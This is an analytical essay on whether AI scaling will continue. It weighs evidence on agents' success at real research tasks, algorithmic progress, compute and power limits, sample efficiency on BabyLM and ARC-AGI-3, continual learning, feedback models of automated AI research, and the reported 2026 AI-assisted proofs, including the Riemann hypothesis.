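In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside the laboratories to estimate that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from the Epoch index and METR's chart would give task lengths more than thirty times as long, and he says the gap is widening.

OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures are compatible with an 80% success rate on tasks of only 16 minutes. The success rate is near 50% at about three hours, so tasks have to be roughly eleven times shorter for it to reach 80%, compared with four times shorter on METR's tasks. Length is therefore a poorer guide to difficulty in real work,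 and agents fail at quite a few short tasks for other reasons. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models.

However, Naam's comparison over time probably understates how much agents have improved, because researchers would give better agents harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate.

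### How much came from ideas

Any of these upward trends could come from more compute, better methods, better data or software around the model, and the scores alone don't show which. Marcus credits much of the recent improvement in coding to code interpreters and checking tools, and the time-horizon chart can't show whether he is right. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found no sign of one on a measure that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools. This suggests that the gains on other measures depended partly on conditions that suit RL-trained models. But longer reasoning, more RL and more inference compute had all arrived within a few months of each other, so Epoch could not separate their effects.

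The cause of a recent acceleration in AI R&D at Anthropic is also disputed. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that AI-assisted research probably explains most of it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs could account for much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR used for its main conclusions.

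*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared over 200 pre-training results from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text to measure how much new ideas had contributed. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, close to Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude. Even so, the paper concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better methods.

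Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked which ideas produced this progress. They calculated that the earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the whole period. They then removed the main inventions from modern small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. Those inventions explained less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature less than another tenfold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

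Gundlach and colleagues found much of the efficiency gain when they compared methods at different scales. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTMs grew as both used more compute. If an advantage grew with the fourth root of compute, for instance, a new method that saved no compute in a small experiment would need a tenth as much as the old one in an experiment 10,000 times larger, and a hundredth as much in one 100 million times larger. Allowing for such effects, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the transformer.

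If these findings are right, some of what is counted as algorithmic progress is growth in compute. The transformer has become more valuable each year since 2017 because companies have trained larger models, even in years when nobody had an idea of comparable importance. This supports the scaling side, because it means compute matters more than the usual accounting suggests. It also supports Sutskever, who is hoping for another discovery like the transformer, because that one change of architecture was worth more than the many smaller refinements combined. It gives the least support to the steady improvement from many small ideas that Aschenbrenner relies on. However, both studies cover only pre-training loss and don't measure RL, which has produced much of the improvement since 2024.

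Ideas that help only at scale also strengthen Patel's objection to Sutskever about small experiments. On a few dozen GPUs, a discovery as important as the transformer may look almost the same as a minor adjustment. Researchers can test an idea at several sizes and estimate its effect at larger ones, but the estimate becomes less reliable the further they extrapolate.

### Power, chips and money

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

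| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 |
| Supply of chips | 9 × 10^29 |
| Training data, including images and video | 2 × 10^30 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^31 |

Each figure is very uncertain, but power is the tightest limit. The available power would allow a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, roughly the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Companies would have to spread such a run over several sites, since a single campus could probably draw only 1 to 5 gigawatts.

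Money may run out sooner. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate it would reach about $14 billion by 2030. These figures include only the share of the hardware's price that a single run uses up, but companies have to buy the whole data centre in advance. They also need the same chips to serve customers and run experiments.

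Spending on compute can't grow much faster than the economy for long, so growth in compute will have to slow unless AI revenue keeps rising at a similar pace. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that existing methods gain value from larger training runs, measured algorithmic progress would then slow as well.

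## Whether models still learn less efficiently than people

If compute and text both become harder to add, how much a model learns from each example matters more. Sutskever's claim that models generalise far worse than people is partly about this efficiency, and researchers have measured some of it.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on about as much language as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child hears 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12, which the organisers rounded up to a limit of 100 million. Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times BabyLM's limit. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) still describes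 trillions of words as typical for training a language model.

According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a bigger network can't make up for having so little text. At BabyLM's limit of about 130 million tokens, the loss caused by limited data is about 2.2, thirty times Chinchilla's. Even an infinitely large network would need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's total loss, which is a seventh of what Chinchilla used and 1,400 times what BabyLM allows. The calculation assumes a single pass through the text and extrapolates to far less data than the formula was meant for. Chinchilla's loss is also an odd target, since Chinchilla has learned many things that no 12-year-old knows.

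Some of the child's advantage may come from evolution, as Amodei argues, but the genome limits how much of that can be knowledge. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The genome is too small to hold that much knowledge, but it has plenty of room for a good way of learning, which Sutskever thinks models lack.

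Children also see and touch things while hearing about them. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) acknowledges that visual input may play a large role in how children learn language. If we counted all sensory input, the child's disadvantage in data would shrink and might disappear. But children born blind learn to speak fluently, so sight probably doesn't explain most of a 100,000-fold difference in words.

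Children can also act to get information. A toddler who asks what a word means gets an example that is useful at that moment, whereas a model in pre-training takes text in whatever order it comes. On this account, which is close to Sutton's, some of the child's advantage comes from getting more useful examples. That would still be a reason to change how models learn.

So the ratio of words shows a real difference but doesn't separate its several causes. It is also weak evidence of how quickly a trained model can learn something new, which matters more for doing a job or making a discovery.

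### Games without instructions

Chollet's original ARC-AGI puzzles tested this by requiring the solver to find a rule that explained a few pairs of coloured grids. Models now do well on them, but practice may be part of the reason. When ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard number code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC-AGI. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained many such puzzles. Developers can also generate and solve millions of similar puzzles for training, so a new test puzzle may differ little from ones the model has already seen.

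ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, uses small video games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and the player needs only basic ideas, like knowing that objects persist and fall and that some things pursue goals. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, whose mechanics are mostly different from those of the public games.

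The score for a level depends on how many actions the player took:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. If a model matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the score measures how much experience a model needs but not how much computation it uses.

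ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. It is hard to say what that person would score on the private games, because ARC Prize's paper calls them harder than the public ones, while its later testing policy says that the private games it uses for leading models are easier.

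At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.5%. A small reinforcement-learning program had led a 2025 preview, which used different games, with 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). General models then improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in the summer, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

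### Why Astra got two scores

The same day, ARC Prize also gave Astra 99.9%. The two results came from different harnesses, a harness being the software that shows a model each frame of the game and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long it makes a compressed version, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

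| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better on its lowest setting with the adapter than on its highest setting without it. OpenAI had found the likely reason in July while investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that those scores came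 from different harnesses. On the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models with each other, but 99.9% seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The lower figure also shows that Astra isn't reliably good at deciding what to write down for later. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after models could finish the games, but people haven't kept it, at least on these games.

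That is strong evidence against the idea that models can't work out unfamiliar rules from little experience. It is weaker evidence about how people and models learn in general, because neither score accounts for how many similar games Astra practised on during training. Under Chollet's definition, that practice would count against Astra. The games are private, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them, but a developer can still generate similar ones to train on. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world. Astra was also expensive, with its best run costing about $340 a game, while a human tester received about $13, plus $5 for finishing.

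Other harnesses can raise scores even more, but it is less clear what those scores measure. Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the model reached 100% inside AVO, an agent system from Nvidia. In earlier tests by the foundation, a harness from Duke raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The people who built that harness had seen some of the games, so their own intelligence contributed to the 97.1%.

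*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* offers another explanation for low scores, which is that models have more trouble perceiving the grid than planning their moves. The Duke harness result suggests that perception wasn't the main obstacle in at least that game, since the model read the same grid and won.

Some newer evidence of generalisation comes from outside ARC-AGI. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, can control robots even on tasks for which it had no explicit training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra. The model also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. If independent testers confirm this, it will be a better answer to Sutskever than the games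 are, because a language model is unlikely to have had much practice with robot arms.

### A score of zero for memory

Astra's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so without the conversation it would have to learn the game again. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a way to measure this weakness. It scores systems on ten areas, worth 10% each, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

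Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new information, including associations between things, the meaning of what one has read or seen, and exact wording. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists scores of zero on all three for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, despite two and a half years of rapid progress between those models.

How much a zero in one area should lower the overall score is a separate question. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system that remembers nothing loses only 10 points when all areas are weighted equally. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* favors averages that penalize a weak area more heavily. With nine areas at 100% and memory at zero, an ordinary average gives 90%, while a geometric mean gives zero because it multiplies the scores together. Neither result seems right, because a person with severe amnesia may still reason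 very well, but few companies would hire them as a manager.

Reynolds also says that models use long contexts and outside databases to "fake persistence". GPT-5 is an old model by now, but a newer model with fixed parameters would also score zero on any test that doesn't count notes as memory. If the notes work, an employer has little reason to care where the model keeps its memories.

### Why new training damages old knowledge

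The obvious alternative to notes is to keep training the model after release. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many things, so training it on new material can ruin what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Training a model on a new example can make it wrong about an old one, even if the model has only two parameters. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both parameters equal to 1. A developer then trains it to output 3 for (1, 0). Because x₂ is zero, w₂ has no effect on the error, so training changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The model now gets (1, 0) right but outputs 4 for (1, 1). Parameters of 3 and −1 would get both right, and the developer would have found them by training on the two examples together.

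Each training step moves a large network's parameters in the direction that reduces the error on the new material fastest. This can increase the error on old material, which training on the new material alone would not detect. Pre-training mostly avoids the problem by mixing everything together. A developer who wanted to add one week of experience could mix in old text again, but every update would then take more computation. If what the model learned was confidential, each customer would also need a separate set of changed parameters.

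Long contexts avoid all this because they leave the parameters unchanged. They take a lot of memory, though. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel estimated for a Llama 3 model, a context of 128,000 tokens takes up about 41 gigabytes. Each new token also takes longer to produce as the context grows if the model uses full attention, which draws on all the earlier text. Summaries and notes are much smaller, but they preserve only what seemed important when the model wrote them. Astra's results in the Standard harness show how much this can hurt performance, even within a single game.

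### Learning while reading

Test-time training is an attempt to get the benefits of both. The model reads a passage and then adjusts some of its parameters before it reads the next one:

W(new) = W(old) − η∇ℓ(W(old); x)

W is the set of parameters that may change, x is the passage and η is the step size. The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicted the passage. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it improves the model's prediction of the passage. As in pre-training, the correct answers come from the text itself, but here the parameters change while the model is in use.

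These steps could easily do more harm than good if the model weren't prepared for them. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) therefore prepares it through meta-learning, or learning to learn. During training, the model adjusts itself as it reads, and training changes its starting parameters so that these adjustments improve its later predictions. On a context of 128,000 tokens, the resulting model was 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention, because its speed doesn't depend on how much it has already read. It also predicted text slightly better and kept that advantage as the context grew, while other fast methods fell behind.

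This is a real advance in handling long contexts, but it is less clear whether it solves continual learning. A model that compresses a book into its parameters has to lose some details, and improving predictions within one long text is much easier than learning from thousands of conversations over several months without forgetting other skills.

ARC-AGI results give some evidence that such training helps with new problems, not just long ones. In 2024, the winning entry used test-time training to score 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, up from about 20% for the best entry four years earlier. In 2025, a team from Nvidia used it with a 4-billion-parameter model to win the ARC-AGI-2 competition, though it scored only 24%.

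Very small models can also do surprisingly well. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, using the public puzzles with the test answers hidden. In September 2026, Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* reported a better result with 75 million parameters and about four hours on one GPU. Neither model was pretrained on internet text, so better methods can replace a huge amount of data on this kind of task. However, both results are self-reported, and the researchers built the grid's two-dimensional structure into their models. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, Vakde's model scored 7% and Cognizant's about 17%. The small models seem to have learned a lot about one family of puzzles but much less that carries over to harder ones.

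*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, 2025) proposes a more general change. It describes a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another, each with its own stream of information. In a transformer, working memory changes with every token while the parameters stay fixed. The paper's "continuum memory system" adds parts that update at speeds in between. One part of the network might update every few hundred tokens, for example, and another every few million. The slower parts could gradually absorb new experience, and would be less likely to lose old knowledge because they change so rarely.

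The team combined this memory with a network that learns how to modify itself and called the result Hope. They report "promising results" on several tests, including continual learning and absorbing new facts. The research is early, and they claim only that more levels could "potentially" unlock effective continual learning. But the paper does propose a specific mechanism for turning working memory into lasting knowledge.

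### Results that would settle it

To show that scale alone closes the gap, a laboratory would have to change only the scale. It could train models of several sizes using the same method, give them the same unfamiliar job, and count how many attempts each needs to reach a given standard. If the count fell steadily as the models got larger, until it matched the number people need, that job would not require a new way of learning. The rise from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 62.7% for Astra looks a little like this, but OpenAI's methods may have changed as much as its models' size.

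If the count instead levelled off well above the human figure, and a different way of learning lowered it with the same data and compute, that would be evidence for Sutskever's view. BabyLM offers a small-scale version of that test, since every entrant has to work with the same small number of words. A method that brought a 100-million-word model close to a 12-year-old's command of language, and kept its advantage in larger models, would be hard to dismiss as a minor refinement.

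Testing lasting memory would take a longer experiment. Two copies of a model could spend six months in the same job, one with fixed parameters and the best available notes, the other using a new method to adjust its parameters as it worked. Examiners would then test both on what happened in the first month, on new problems that draw on many earlier cases, and on skills they had before they started. If the copy with notes improved as much as a new human employee, longer contexts and better notes would be enough. If it stopped improving after a few weeks while the other copy continued, and the other copy lost none of its old skills, continual learning would need the new method. The same experiment would be a good test of reports that SSI has already solved continual learning.

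## Whether AI systems can find the missing ideas themselves

If models trained by present methods become good enough researchers, they could find the better learning method that Sutskever thinks is missing. He would then be right that current models lack something important, but scaling would still have been the way to get it, as Amodei argues. Greenblatt and at least one *AI 2027* author expect roughly this.

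A model that learns inefficiently would have to discover how to learn efficiently. This is possible in principle, since people built calculators without being able to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. But someone has to judge which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, and METR found that models still do worse at work that requires judgement.

### A feedback model

Suppose that AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input doubles. Let r be the number of further doublings of efficiency that each doubling of research input yields. Starting from one doubling, three rounds go like this:

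| | Doublings gained (r = 1.2) | Efficiency compared with the start | Doublings gained (r = 0.7) | Efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gain | 1 | 2 times | 1 | 2 times |
| Round 1 | 1.20 | 4.6 times | 0.70 | 3.2 times |
| Round 2 | 1.44 | 12 times | 0.49 | 4.6 times |
| Round 3 | 1.73 | 41 times | 0.34 | 5.8 times |

When r is 1.2, each round brings a bigger gain than the last, but when r is 0.7, the gains shrink and never total more than 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold improvement. So automating all AI research would not by itself guarantee an acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find too quickly for the extra researchers to make up the difference.

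The table ignores how long each round takes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a continuous version in which progress keeps slowing when r is below 1 but never quite stops. They estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts r at about 1, the threshold below which progress slows.

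That figure could easily be too high or too low. The estimates of algorithmic progress that they collect range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pre-training to tenfold a year for all of training. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1. They all come from years when training runs were growing quickly. If new methods mainly help at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, the same research on a fixed number of chips would have achieved less.

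### While people still do part of the work

AI systems don't do all the research yet, so better software raises research input by less than the table assumes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much a better model would have to speed up research for the loop to sustain itself. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, those 4.5 points also have to double research effort, or the next gain will be smaller. Research effort therefore has to grow by about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

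Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate of the actual gains. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic staff reported that another recent model, Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, so by their estimate the loop was not yet sustaining itself.

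An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, though. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in the autumn, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model was less than 4.5 points better, such a gain would exceed the 15% threshold.

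Self-reports are a poor basis for that conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the earlier fourfold claim, taken literally, would require AI to be as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including time in meetings. The article describes this as very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the risks of automated research, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

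Counting code avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled what each researcher achieves if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

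Reliance on people could also slow the loop, even if AI labour becomes very cheap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that lets each chip do more AI research from progress that shrinks the set of tasks only people can do. Its model treats research tasks as complements, so running more copies of the same AI helps less and less while some tasks still require a person. If choosing the right research direction is one of those tasks, a million AI programmers may not get a laboratory much closer to Sutskever's idea.

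### Whether chips hold the researchers back

Researchers need chips for experiments, so having a hundred times as many AI researchers might only make the wait for chips longer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company uses σ% more compute per researcher.

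When σ is above 1, more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for instance by improving their design, and the outcome depends on r as before. When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. An explosion is then possible only if discoveries make later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have started an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got two contradictory estimates. Measuring compute directly gave a σ of 2.58. Measuring it by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. As a check, they repeated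 the first estimate with compute prices calculated differently and got 0.89.

To see what is at stake, suppose that compute stays fixed and that researchers and compute contribute equally at the start. Whitfill and Wu's formula then gives these increases in research effort:

| σ | With 10 times the researchers | With 100 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | No limit |
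| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 7.3 times | 325 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase | No increase |

The middle row shows that falling below 1 matters less than it might seem. A ceiling of 325 times today's research effort would rule out an endless explosion but could still allow several discoveries as important as the transformer.

The estimate near zero is also the less reliable of the two. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the result "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the ratio has changed much over the years, neither of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates is reliable.

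They also assume that AI systems are no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI systems became much better at this, a company could replace many of its large experiments with small ones, and the bottleneck would ease.

### What the companies report

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. By March 2028, it aims to have a model that can advance deep learning and alignment research. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

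The most consequential claim is Anthropic's statement to investors on 10 November that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The statement appeared in its prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this version of the prospectus with two earlier ones. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

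The threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. This last condition is close to requiring that the feedback loop sustain itself. Anthropic's answer is a forecast based partly on figures it has kept private, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, so the same statement about it can both alarm regulators and please investors.

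METR's independent assessment, published five days before that last amendment, supports part of the claim. It found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If that estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

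METR's result carries some weight because it went against expectations. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

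The kind of help AI gives researchers matters more than the amount for finding Sutskever's missing idea. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He also defended the heavy redactions, saying that the redacted material would give competitors a roadmap for going faster.

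Tests outside the companies have had similar results. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer agents have since been released. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on real research tasks of 16 minutes or less, which also suggests that they need a lot of supervision. But a laboratory can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, so an unreliable agent could still make an important discovery if someone can recognise it.

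### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the best place to look for original ideas from AI, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October, it published hundreds of manuscripts at once, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts as 706 significant results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

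On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper.

The next day, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, certified the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they checked both that the proof was valid and that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis. The second check matters because a computer will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated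 the checks and found no errors.

The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, though the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version of the hypothesis, which the joint certificate doesn't cover.

It is much less clear whether the proof is original. The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in March that such a problem probably needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof contains one or the other, but nobody has yet been able to identify it. Alpöge himself doesn't understand every argument. But Tao may have been wrong, and a very long combination of known techniques may have been enough.

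Blind search can't explain how the proof was found. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz. Even with only two plausible choices per line, there would be 2^76,000 candidates, far more than any computer could try. Lean makes the search easier by confirming intermediate results one at a time, but someone or something has to choose which ones are worth proving. Chollet would presumably recognise this as the guided search he has long asked for, and guiding a search well is hard to distinguish from having ideas.

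Alpöge chose a promising approach, and the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz gave him credit for guiding the exploration (*Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026)). Claude then made technical advances beyond Alpöge's command of the subject. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of making a chain of constructions called theta lifts as long as the square root of a quantity X in the argument (International Business Times, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026)). That sounds like a clever choice of parameter for an existing technique, but it is one detail from a very long proof.

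In October, OpenAI had already announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called that "a colossal shock", and the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" (Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*).

On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete 900-page draft proof that he had worked on for nearly 12 years without AI. His former doctoral adviser considers it credible. If the proof holds up, a person was able to find the necessary ideas without AI, and Claude mainly added speed. The gain in speed would still be very large, since Alpöge says he and Claude worked on their proof for about six weeks.

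### From proofs to learning methods

A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might also be able to find a better way of learning, but a learning method is harder to check than a proof. The proof checker Lean can reject a bad step with little compute, and a valid proof stays valid. The advantages of a new learning method may appear only at scale, as the transformer's did, so testing the method properly could take a large training run, and compute would again be a bottleneck.

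AI systems could still start with small tests. A program can measure how much a new method learns from 100 million words, or from 50 attempts at an unfamiliar game, without a human judge. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in tasks like these, where success is easy to verify. They suggest that an advanced but narrow system, just by trying to improve its benchmark scores, could come across a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps updating its parameters after release. Such an algorithm would be very close to what Sutskever and Patel are asking for.

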